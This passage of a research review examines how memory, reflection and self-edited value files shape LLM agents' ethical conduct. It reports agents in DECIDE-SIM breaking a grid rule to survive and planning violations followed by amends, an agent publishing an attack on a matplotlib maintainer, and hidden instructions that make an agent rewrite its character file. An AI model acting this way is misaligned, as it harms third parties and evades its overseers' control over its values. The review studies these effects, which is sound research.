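Single behaviours can also persist during a conversation. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, gave three open models series of related questions and recorded whether each answer contained a refusal, a hallucination (a false answer) or sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). They measured persistence by adding two probabilities:

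$$T = P(\text{present} \mid \text{present before}) + P(\text{absent} \mid \text{absent before})$$

$T$ would be 1 if the previous answer made no difference. It averaged 1.31, ranging from about 1.12 for hallucinations to about 1.58 for refusals. In this model, the influence of one answer is multiplied by $T-1$ with each further answer. A refusal would therefore have about 7% of its initial influence after five answers, unless something such as a memory search brought it back.

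Carryover was weaker when the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated. Past conduct may therefore matter most in similar cases. But similar questions also tend to deserve similar answers, so a model might refuse two in a row simply because both were harmful.

### Copying retrieved examples

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents with long-term memory, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. The more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output stored with that earlier task, a pattern the researchers call "experience-following".

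Near-identical traffic situations call for near-identical paths, so the similarity alone doesn't prove copying. In a second test, which provides better evidence, the researchers retrieved the same examples for the driving agent but replaced its own stored paths with correct ones. Its performance improved at once. When the agent stored everything it did, the performance gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions grew during the run. Its flawed paths had become examples for later ones, which were then stored too.

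Performance depended heavily on what the harness stored. All versions of an agent started with the same 100 to 180 records.

| What the harness adds to memory | Health records (% correct) | Driving (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

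Deleting memory records helped when the harness could judge them accurately. It used the known answers to find and remove memory records that had repeatedly led to poor results, which raised accuracy on health records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, the same method lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model could mistake useful memory records for bad ones.

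Moral decisions seldom have a known answer to check against, so the filter's designer has to choose a standard. If the hospital kept only records that a deontologist would approve of, deontology would still shape the stored records after it was removed from the prompt. If a model with no assigned framework filtered the records, it might gradually remove whatever was distinctive about either agent's conduct.

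Deleting rarely used records poses another risk. For the health-records agent, Xiong and colleagues deleted every record that had not been retrieved during the last 200 tasks. This shrank the memory by at least 70% and changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. But cases where different ethical frameworks lead to different choices may be rare. If the agent encounters unaudited billing errors only twice a year, its records of how it handled them could be among the first deleted.

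The search for past records can also make the agents behave more alike, even if both copy their records faithfully. An audited and an unaudited under-billing may differ by only one line about the supplier, so a search for similar text could easily return the wrong one. The utilitarian agent might then copy an old decision to report an audited error, and so report an error that it should ignore under its own framework.

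### Good and bad histories

*Echoes of Deeds* tests how an unrelated moral history affects a new choice. In a typical prompt, the model plays Alex and reads about one thing Alex did last week. A utility company then mistakenly credits Alex with €30, and the model must choose whether to return all, half or none of it. The past act may be good, bad or neutral (for example, "having an opinion"). At least three people had rated each act, with at least 80% agreement.

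The experiment measured the probability that each of eight small open models assigned to the most moral option, using 120 pairings of histories and choices. It rotated the option letters to cancel out any preference for a particular letter. The table shows the average change in that probability, in percentage points.

| Model | Good history compared with neutral | Bad history compared with neutral | Good compared with bad |
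|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | −5.6 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | −2.2 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | −1.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | −1.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 | 4.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 | 2.4 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

Good histories made the moral choice more likely on average in every model, and the change was statistically significant in five. No change after bad histories was significant on this measure. The estimates are imprecise. Even for Gemma 2 9B, the 95% interval for the difference between good and bad histories runs from 6.8 to 24.6 points.

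No model showed licensing. Hints of compensation appeared when the prompt contained three past acts instead of one. As more of the acts became bad, Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B moved towards the moral choice. Most of the other models barely changed, and only Llama 3.2 3B moved steadily away from it. Adding good acts had a clearer effect, as five models moved steadily towards the moral choice.

In another version of the experiment, someone other than Alex did the good deed. This weakened the effect in four models, but in three of them the other person's deed still influenced Alex's choice, with 56% to 67% of the original effect remaining. If agents react in the same way, a shared memory store could spread one agent's conduct to the others.

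Only two models showed a significantly larger effect from good deeds than from pleasant events with no moral content, and both had small effects to begin with. In Gemma 2 9B, a pleasant event produced about 39% of the shift that a good deed did. Some of what looks like moral consistency may therefore be a general response to positive text.

These histories were also much less relevant than the ones a working agent would retrieve. The models read about a single unrelated act that they had not performed, while the purchasing agent would see its own handling of a similar invoice. A more relevant history could have a stronger effect, but *Echoes of Deeds* doesn't test this.

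### Memory of wrongdoing, with guilt attached

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) study agents that remember their own wrongdoing. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give power to each other, or take ten units from a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt describes using the grid as "a major ethical violation".

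The researchers added simulated guilt. After an agent used the grid, its prompt included a message about strong guilt and "an impulse to rectify my mistake" for about three turns. A similar message about satisfaction followed cooperation. In the version with "moral memory", the harness also stored a lasting entry each time an agent used the grid, recording the turn, the act, and the guilt and impulse to make amends that supposedly followed.

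The table shows how many times the four agents used the grid per run, averaged over ten runs. When power was scarce, they could all survive only if they shared the battery fairly or broke the rule. When it was plentiful, they needed neither source.

| Condition | Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added emotions | 36.0 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
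| Prompt describes the emotions in advance | 8.5 | 2.7 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Guilt, satisfaction and memory | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Most of the reduction in violations under scarcity came without memory. Guilt alone reduced Gemini's violations from 36.0 to 8.8, while adding memory to the full system reduced them from 8.2 to 5.7. Adding memory accounted for about 8% of the total reduction for Gemini and 11% for Qwen, but it removed 30% and 43% of the remaining violations, respectively.

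Even this smaller effect can't be attributed to remembering the act. Each memory entry repeated the guilt message, so memory may have worked just by making permanent a message that would otherwise have lasted three turns. Mohammadi and Yavari did not test memory without guilt. A plain entry such as "On turn 4, I used the grid and gained ten units" might have had no effect or served as an example to copy.

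The logs show that guilt-prompted agents sometimes tried to compensate after using the grid. They apologised, called meetings and tried to give power away, but they offered it to other agents, so it didn't help the hospitals they had harmed. When the prompt described guilt in advance, some agents planned to break the rule first and make amends later. In effect, they treated a planned good deed as permission for a bad one, which Mohammadi and Yavari call "transactional morality".

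### A series of small choices

Remembered consequences may affect an agent differently from remembered acts. In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) adapted an experiment in which people could spend money to reduce the electric shocks given to someone else, and gave 11 models a text version in five formats. In two formats, the model made a single decision about what to do. In the other three, it decided how much to spend on each of a series of trials, and in one of these the prompt also described how the other person's hand moved after every shock.

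The models kept £0.36 and £0.55 on average in the two single-decision formats. They kept £7.28 and £7.31 in the two series without descriptions of the hand, and £4.86 in the series with descriptions. Nine of the 11 models kept more in the basic series than in the basic single decision. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max, kept nothing in any format.

This doesn't show that memory of earlier trials made the models more selfish, because the question changed along with the format, from "What would you choose to do?" to a request for an amount, and no version of the series hid the earlier trials. The effect of the descriptions is easier to interpret. They significantly reduced the money kept by four models, including GPT-4o, which went from £10.00 to £3.19. The people in the original experiment instead kept more as the set-up became more realistic.

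A purchasing agent's memory could likewise record only that it stayed silent about an error, or also that the supplier later dismissed the clerk responsible. A utilitarian agent has an obvious reason to consider the dismissal, while a deontological agent should have reported the error either way. Detailed records of consequences might therefore make the two agents behave more alike, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this because they did not assign frameworks to their models.

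### Remembering what the user believes

Memory can also preserve a user's moral views. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user defended a moral view that would justify doing wrong. They then asked the model a two-option moral question, drawn from 200 cases with broad agreement about the right answer. They mainly measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the answer the user's view favoured.

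OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it had the full conversation in its context, and in 41.2% when it had notes extracted by the commercial memory system Mem0 instead. With two other memory systems, the rate was 34.3% for MemOS and 18.1% for Zep. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0.

The main cause seems to be that the extracted notes often kept the user's opinion and dropped the assistant's objections. With Mem0, models switched almost as often when the assistant had criticised the user's view (42.1%) as when it had supported it (43.7%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism. Replacing the notes with summaries that covered both sides reduced Mem0's usual rate from 41.0% to 12.8%.

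How the harness presented the notes also affected how often models switched. In one comparison, models switched in 31.2% of cases when the notes appeared as memories and in 20.0% when the same notes appeared as chat history.

Suppose a hospital manager told both purchasing agents that large suppliers should catch their own mistakes. If each agent objected but its memory kept only the manager's remark, both might later stay silent about such a mistake, and the difference between their frameworks would shrink. Two managers with opposing views could also lead two agents that started with the same framework to diverge. Bensal and colleagues did not test whether a framework prompt would help a model resist such influence.

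### Which way memory moves the gap

None of these experiments varied an ethical framework, but their results can still show how memory might change a gap between frameworks. Even a simple tendency towards consistency can have opposite effects.

In Gemma 2 9B, a good history raised the log odds of the moral choice, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.04. If the deontological agent that reports 90% of unaudited errors and the utilitarian agent that reports 60% both retrieve records of honest reporting, perhaps from audited cases, the same shift would raise their rates to 96% and 81%. The gap would fall from 30 points to 15 because the deontological agent had little room to improve.

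The gap between the two agents would widen if they retrieved different records. If the deontological agent retrieved records of honest reports and the utilitarian agent retrieved records of silence that had no effect on it, their rates would be 96% and 60%, a gap of 36 points. If the records of silence instead acted like Gemma's bad histories, which lowered the log odds by 0.61, the utilitarian agent's rate would drop to 45% and the gap would reach 51 points. The 51-point figure is less reliable because the effect of bad histories was not statistically significant.

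These calculations cover a single choice. The driving agent's growing errors suggest that a difference could keep growing when each output becomes an example for the next, although those errors were not moral. The difference should persist best when the memory keeps detailed records of cases where the frameworks disagree and the search can tell those cases apart.

A reversal seems least likely on present evidence. It would probably require strong licensing, which no model in *Echoes of Deeds* showed, or strong compensation, which only two models showed, both faintly. The utilitarian agent would also need to regard its silence as wrong, and its framework gives it no reason to record the silence that way. That judgement would have to come from the harness, as in DECIDE-SIM, or from the model itself when it later rereads its records without the utilitarian prompt.

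## Reflection and agents that rewrite their own principles

A stored record affects a decision only if the harness retrieves it, but the harness sends the agent's standing instructions to the model with every call. In some agents, the model can reflect on its records and then edit the file that states its values, which moves a lesson from the records into the instructions.

Suppose the hospital's utilitarian agent has kept quiet about a dozen unaudited billing errors. When the model reads those records together, it could write "Treat suppliers' mistakes as savings", which would turn a dozen separate judgements into a policy. It could also write "Stop passing off concealment as thrift" and start reporting the errors. The same records could lead to either rule, depending on how the model judges them, and the file it is about to edit partly shapes that judgement.

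### From memories to principles

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, built a simulation that makes each step of this process explicit:

1. An agent can record a memory each turn and score its importance from 1 to 10. The instructions suggest 3 for an ordinary move, 7 for a genuine moral choice and 10 for betraying or upholding a central value.
2. The harness adds up the scores of new memories until the total reaches a threshold.
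3. The harness then shows the model its original profile, its current profile and a selection of important memories. Each profile lists values, moral boundaries, personality and goals.
4. The model draws conclusions and decides whether to revise the current profile. The prompt warns that "most reflections change nothing".
5. Every later prompt includes both profiles.

A starting framework could affect when an agent reflects as well as what it concludes. If agents reflect once their importance scores total 60, a deontological agent that treats each unaudited billing error as a moral choice and scores it 7 would reflect after nine errors, while a utilitarian agent that scores each one 3 would reflect after twenty. These scores are invented, but any framework that changes what an agent considers important should have some effect on when it reflects.

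### Fixed, editable and paired files

Some designers try to keep the value file fixed. The character file in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ends with "Don't modify this file. Read only." Just above that line is an instruction to the agent to read and update its files, so the protection depends on which instruction the model follows. Wilson and colleagues instead withheld write permission for the value file, which works whatever the model does.

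*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) explains that an OpenClaw agent, its owner and its subagents can all edit the agent's default character file, and that an attacker can get the agent to edit it by hiding instructions in text the agent reads. A change to the file is therefore weak evidence that the agent changed its own mind.

Some systems keep an agent's original principles or persona alongside an editable copy. In MicroVerse, the model sees both on every turn. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent its own copy of a shared persona, and a person can later merge the agent's improvements into the shared version. L3M builds the agent's instructions from the copy, so the original doesn't stay in the model's instructions as the copy changes, though people can still compare the two or restore the original.

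Griffiths and Kalish analysed chains of learners who each see only the previous learner's output. An agent that rewrites its values from the current file alone resembles such a chain, and their analysis suggests that its starting framework should gradually give way to the model's own tendencies. Showing the agent its original framework at every reflection should act much like a prompt that stays in place, preserving some of the difference between agents that started with different frameworks. An editable file could also increase that difference, if each edit made another in the same direction more likely.

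### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The best-known case of possible drift in a character file began in February 2026. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed what Willison (2026) describes as a minor potential performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

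The agent's anonymous operator later released its character file, which Shambaugh reproduces in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. OpenClaw's template opens with the statement that the agent is "becoming someone". Rathbun's file opened with "Your a scientific programming God!" instead. The file's instructions included having strong opinions, not standing down and championing free speech. It ended with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was.

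If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, this would be a plausible example of amplification. An agent told to have strong opinions would have faced criticism, added "Don't stand down" to its file, and then read the next criticism with that line in its context.

Who wrote the lines is uncertain, though. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared or changed, and says the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh lists further evidence that the agent edited the file itself: the template contains text inviting it to, many of the lines read like AI text, and the operator says he sent the agent only replies of five to ten words. But some lines contain spelling mistakes and sound distinctly human, and the file included an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any edits. Shambaugh thinks the operator and the agent most likely both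 contributed. He puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%, whether the operator wrote the file or the agent edited it. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

The agent's own comment on the file was "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

Wilson and colleagues cite the case as documented drift through self-editing, a stronger claim than Shambaugh makes. A dated history of the file, of the kind L3M's version-controlled copies could provide, might have settled whether the agent edited it. But the operator switched between models from several companies, so even a confirmed edit might reflect a change of model more than anything the agent had experienced.

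### Twenty-five agents in a desert

MicroVerse records the edits missing from the Rathbun case. Ng and colleagues placed 25 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where agents died if they ran out of water. The agents could trade, talk, scavenge and attack. Eight had helpful personas, six were neutral survivors, four were self-interested and seven were ruthless. Veyra, a medic, started with the boundary "I will not refuse aid to the dying". Vell, a poisoner, had only "I will not kill a child", and Mire had no boundaries at all. The software did not enforce any of these boundaries.

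The main pilot had nine runs of up to 300 turns, three at each of three levels of water use, with a reflection threshold of 60. The agents added 111 moral boundaries in total. The largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". Drusa, a ruthless cult leader, added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power".

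It isn't clear that rules like these bring different ethical frameworks closer together. A utilitarian purchasing agent that resolved to stop deceiving itself might become more honest with suppliers, or it might only calculate more carefully the benefits of withholding information from them.

The ruthless agents gained few rules that protected other people. Ng and colleagues give a breakdown for one run at each level of water use. In the run with the lowest use, the ruthless group had a net gain of nine boundaries, but a net gain of only one constraint protecting others. Mire added five boundaries, only one of which protected anyone else. No group had a net loss of boundaries in any of the three runs. These counts show no sign of the erosion that Ng and colleagues expected scarcity to cause, although they can't show whether a new boundary was weaker than the existing ones.

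Deaths also make the comparison harder. Three agents survived the run with the lowest water use and none survived the two harsher ones, so agents under greater pressure had less time to accumulate memories and reflect. Nine agents changed their boundaries in the first of these runs and four in each of the others, but these counts are not clear evidence that hardship makes principles more stable. Hale, a self-interested water trader, died before reflecting in six of the nine runs. In another, it lived long enough to revise its profile five times.

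### Changing the threshold

In a separate test, Ng and colleagues ran the 25 agents once at each of three reflection thresholds. Each run lasted 40 turns, with the middle level of water use.

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average turn of first revision | Survivors | Net change in ruthless agents' constraints protecting others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 | +2 |
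| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 | 0 |

A lower threshold gave the agents more chances to revise, and more of them revised, and did so earlier. The design nearly guarantees this result, but it matters for experiments on ethical frameworks because a short test with a high threshold could make starting values look stable by giving agents no chance to change them.

It is much less clear whether the threshold affects the direction of change. Only eight of the 75 agent histories included a revision, and each included just one. The most helpful group had no net change in protective constraints at any threshold. Two extra constraints among seven ruthless agents would narrow the difference between the groups slightly, but one more run could easily have given a different result.

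Ng and colleagues say they can't tell whether the ruthless agents were responding to experience or to the model's training in helpful behaviour, because they had no comparison group without personas. The prompts may also have encouraged change. The system prompt ends with the instruction to "become whoever you become", and agents are shown both an original and a current self, which suggests that the two differ. Ng and colleagues propose testing this by hiding the original self during reflection.

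The counting method adds uncertainty. A keyword list sorts each new boundary into a category, and one person corrects the results. The word "anyone" marks a boundary as protecting others, so without correction, "I will not trust anyone" would go in that category.

A larger problem is that the study measures changes in text, which may not match changes in conduct. Hale, for example, wrote in its revisions that it had failed its boundaries "through *reorganization*, not through clear choice", and coined "search-theater" for looking busy without searching effectively, but it completed no trades over that whole history. A purchasing agent could likewise write "I will never hide a debt" and then file the next billing error under "discrepancies to review". To test whether the edit changed its conduct, researchers would have to give the agent an unaudited invoice before and after the edit.

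### Sudden and gradual pressure

Ng and colleagues predict, but have not tested, that a sudden shock will remove moral boundaries that would survive a gradual increase in pressure. This would be a form of path dependence. The natural test would bring two groups of agents to the same level of scarcity, one suddenly and the other in steps, and then compare their remaining boundaries.

A difference right after the shock would show that the route mattered for a while. Researchers would then need to keep both groups under identical conditions long enough to see whether their profiles converged. A sudden shortage would probably also kill more agents before they could reflect, so researchers would have to separate changes within agents from differences in which agents survived.

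Another untested hypothesis is that agents whose memories describe their violations as justified will later revise more of their boundaries. If so, a purchasing agent that records its silence as a saving for patients would be more likely to change its principles later, while one that records that it concealed a debt may keep its old boundary and continue to break it.

### Traits that can move only so far

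Stability is easier to measure with numerical traits than with lists of boundaries, but the result depends heavily on the rules for changing the traits. Lan started simulated agents at either 0.80 or 0.20 on agreeableness and on conscientiousness, then gave them histories of cooperation, betrayal or brief disruption. In the 12 histories where traits could change, starting and final values correlated at 0.96 for agreeableness and 0.99 for conscientiousness.

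The software capped each trait's movement at 0.03 in each of four periods, or 0.12 in total. High and low agents started 0.60 apart, so even the most disruptive combination of changes could not have lowered the correlation below about 0.92. In the four histories of brief disruption, the traits did not move at all, which raised the correlation for agreeableness. The result is little evidence of whether personality, let alone an ethical framework, would stay stable under reflection without such a cap.

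The changes within the cap suggest that the starting difference was fading slowly rather than permanent. In the cooperative histories, the agents that started low rose by 0.12, the most the cap allowed, and those that started high rose by 0.08, so the gap narrowed only from 0.60 to 0.56. But the reported averages imply that by the last period the high agents had stopped rising while the low ones were still rising at the maximum rate. If that had continued, the gap would have closed after about 19 more periods.

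Small changes in traits could also accompany lasting changes in action. After repeated betrayal, the agreeableness scores of the two agents that started high had fallen to 0.68. One agent moved from principled cooperation to assertive enforcement of rules, and the other from accommodation to self-protective detachment. Both kept their new approach to the end. None of the agents with the same kind of memory but frozen traits changed category, while six of the 12 agents with an ordinary persona prompt and memory, but no capped traits, did. Lan ran each combination only once, so luck may explain some of these switches. The switches still show that trait scores can stay highly correlated while behaviour changes.

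### Restoring the original file

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original file repairs drift in its values, using an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The original file asked for careful reasoning that acknowledged uncertainty, while an edited version asked for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. One agent built up memories under the edited file, and Tallam then restored the original but kept the memories. A second model scored the answers to five tasks, including how to handle a suspicious payment.

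| File and memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original file restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam measures how much of the shift remained by dividing the distance still left from the starting point by the full distance the agent had moved:

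$$H = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

By this measure, about two-thirds of the shift towards decisiveness remained after the repair, as did 94% of the shift in thoroughness. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only five tasks and one model, but the restored agent clearly behaved differently from one that had never changed.

The cause is less clear, because users repeatedly expressed a preference for speed and confidence during the memory phase. The restored agent may have been following those stored preferences more than habits it formed under the edited file. Tallam did not include an agent that kept the original file throughout and received the same preferences, a comparison that would separate the two explanations.

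Under either explanation, the hospital might not fix the drift by restoring a deontological file after a year. The agent would still retrieve its old records of silence and any notes from managers who had praised the savings. At its next reflection, it would read the restored principles alongside that evidence and could edit them again.

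## Distilling experience into written skills

If the model has distilled a purchasing agent's records of fifty under-billed invoices into a skill, the agent doesn't have to reread them when the next such invoice arrives. The skill may outlast both the framework prompt and the records.

The experiments on skill distillation concern task errors, unsafe procedures and bad luck, so applying their results to agents with different ethical frameworks is an inference.

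### From a record to a rule

*SkillsVote* (2026) describes a skill as a combination of procedural text, scripts, the software they depend on, and the limits within which the skill applies. Systems differ in detail, but most build a library in roughly this way:

1. The harness selects episodes worth learning from, usually successful ones.
2. A model summarises each episode, or several together, as a rule, a procedure or a program.
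3. The harness stores the result with a short description.
4. When a new task resembles the description, the harness adds the skill to the model's context.
5. The model or the harness later revises, merges or deletes skills.

Some systems, such as Voyager, test each skill before storing it. Untested skills can make an agent perform worse than it would with no skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a benchmark in which skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered their success rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points and helped in only one of five configurations.

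The table shows skills the hospital's four agents might write after a few months of billing errors, and what might remain of them after a summary omits the reasons.

| Agent | Skill with its reason | Skill without its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Report under-billing if the supplier audits, because a dispute could stop deliveries. | Report under-billing. |
| Deontological | Pay for what arrived, whatever the bill shows, because the hospital agreed to. | Pay for what arrived. |
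| Care-based | Phone the account manager before sending a correction, because a clerk may get the blame and patients need the deliveries. | Phone the account manager before sending a correction. |
| Virtue | Correct errors that favour the hospital as promptly as those that hurt it, because that is what honesty requires. | Correct all errors promptly. |

Without their reasons, the utilitarian, deontological and virtue skills recommend much the same thing. A skill in the form of code can hide the difference completely:

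```
owed = boxes_delivered * price_per_box
if billed < owed:
    report_error(supplier, owed)
pay(supplier, owed)
```

A deontological agent could write this program on principle, and a utilitarian agent could write it because every supplier so far had audited its accounts. The harness can then run the program without asking the model to judge each invoice. The program would keep reporting errors even if the hospital deleted the framework prompt or replaced the model.

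A skill can also state a framework openly. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) includes a skill file that ranks moral values and gives rules for settling conflicts between them when the agent plans, communicates or uses tools. But the prompts that extract skills from experience often leave no obvious place for moral reasons. One such prompt, in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), specifies just two fields, one for when to use the rule and one for its content. A model could add a reason to the content field, but it isn't instructed to.

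### What counts as a success

The choice of episodes can favour one framework before the model writes anything. The extraction prompt in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) lets a model store a rule only if the agent made an identifiable decision, an observed result links that decision to progress or to avoiding an error, and the rule stays useful without names and other specifics.

Staying silent about an unaudited error could easily meet the second condition, because the invoice closes and the accounts show a saving of €43,200. Reporting it costs the hospital that sum and may bring no visible benefit, so the harness might not store the episode as a lesson. The third condition could work against the care-based agent, because its reasoning depends on who the clerk is and what that supplier's manager will accept.

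*Unified Context Evolution* calls for the most surprising finding from a successful episode, and gives the example of an action that works without an expected prerequisite. Closing an invoice without paying the full debt fits that description.

A different measure of success would favour a different framework. If the hospital scored its agents on how often their accounts matched the delivery notes, honest reports would count as successes and silence as a failure. Under either measure, both agents would learn from episodes chosen by the same standard, so their libraries would probably grow more alike.

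### Losing the condition

*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives a formal account of what goes wrong when a note keeps an action but drops its condition. Let $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the history $H$ justifies a lesson, and $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ the situations that the written memory $m$ covers. The memory is too broad if it covers any situation outside that range:

$$\operatorname{sc}(m) \setminus \operatorname{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

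This is write-time overgeneralisation. Read-time overgeneralisation occurs when the note states the right condition but the agent applies the note where that condition doesn't hold. In the simplest example, acting directly is right in one context, $c_0$, and harmful in all others. An agent that follows a note including this context never does harm. If the note omits the context, the agent does harm at a rate of $P(x \neq c_0)$, the share of situations $x$ that differ from $c_0$.

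Suppose 70% of the hospital's suppliers audit their accounts. The deontological agent reports every billing error, while the utilitarian agent reports only those the supplier would find, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the utilitarian agent's rule loses its condition and becomes "report under-billing", the agent also reports the other 30% and the gap disappears. If the agent has instead learned "pay the billed amount when a large supplier doesn't audit" and that rule becomes "pay the billed amount", it reports nothing and the gap grows to 100 points. Dropping the condition from a rule can therefore cause either wash-out or amplification, depending on which half of the agent's policy reaches the library.

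Each round of revision can remove more of a rule's conditions. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines one run in which an agent that had learned from household tasks was left with nine rules after 200 rounds of consolidation. Some were too general to favour any particular action. An ethical equivalent might be "handle billing errors responsibly", which all four of the hospital's agents could accept but which would not help any of them decide what to do.

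*SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how a series of reasonable edits can shift a rule towards the most recent case. It proposes keeping links from each rule to the episodes behind it. In a document-reading task, a model that followed those links could split one confused rule about units and currency symbols into two stable ones. With similar links, the utilitarian agent could discover that "report under-billing" came entirely from episodes with suppliers that audit.

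*Skill-V* (2026) tests stored skills against new experience and revises them when the evidence shows that they apply too widely or too narrowly. This would work less well for the unaudited errors, because staying silent about them never produces evidence that anything went wrong.

### Errors that return in new rules

Deleting a bad skill may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call error reproduction:

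$$s_{\text{parent}} \longrightarrow e_j \longrightarrow H \longrightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

A stored abstraction $s_{\text{parent}}$, such as a rule or summary, enters the agent's context and affects how it carries out task $j$. The harness saves the resulting trajectory $e_j$, a record of actions and observations. Later, the harness retrieves $e_j$ as part of a set of records $H$, and the model infers a new abstraction $s_{\text{candidate}}$ from that set. If $s_{\text{parent}}$ contained an error, $s_{\text{candidate}}$ can repeat it, even if $s_{\text{parent}}$ is not in the model's context when it makes the inference.

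The utilitarian agent at the hospital might follow a rule to pay the billed amount. If an engineer deletes both the rule and the framework prompt, the records still show dozens of low invoices that the agent paid as billed and closed without complaint, so the model writes the rule again.

Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory to see how stored rules affect performance. Trajectory memory kept only records of past tasks, abstraction memory supplied only the rules and summaries derived from those records, and joint memory supplied both. The fourth, Anti-Persistence, kept the records, wrote new guidance for a task when past results suggested it would help, and discarded that guidance afterwards.

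Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. They used three open models and three benchmarks (household chores, online shopping and elementary science), and ran each combination with three random seeds. The table shows results after the tenth round, averaged across the three benchmarks, and includes an agent without memory.

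| Memory | Llama-4-Scout (% successful) | Qwen3-Coder-Next (% successful) | Gemma-4-31B (% successful) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Trajectories | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Abstractions | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Both | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Trajectories and temporary guidance | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

Adding stored abstractions to trajectories removed nearly all the benefit of memory for Llama, the weakest model, but slightly helped Gemma, the strongest. The system that used temporary guidance also learned when to write guidance and what kind to write, so its success doesn't by itself show that storing rules is harmful.

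A more direct test used the same system and varied only whether it stored its guidance. Storing it lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on household tasks and from 46.3% to 34.0% on shopping tasks. Qwen's success rate fell from 96.0% to 92.7% on household tasks and from 54.0% to 47.3% on shopping tasks.

There is much less evidence that reproduced errors caused these losses. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were themselves flagged more often than other rules, by as much as 55 percentage points. But a rule about difficult tasks, and the rules derived from it, will tend to be retrieved in difficult tasks, so they could all be flagged even if they are sound. The researchers also lack the group sizes needed to judge how reliable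 the difference is, and they describe the result as an association.

In another test, Qwen attempted 30 tasks that involved operating apps, using deliberately useful skills, deliberately faulty ones or none. It succeeded 40% of the time with the useful skills, 20% with the faulty ones and 23% with none. The faulty skills did little immediate damage, but the test did not check whether they affected later rules.

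Wang and colleagues also break the process into probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{a flagged rule with a flagged ancestor enters the library}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

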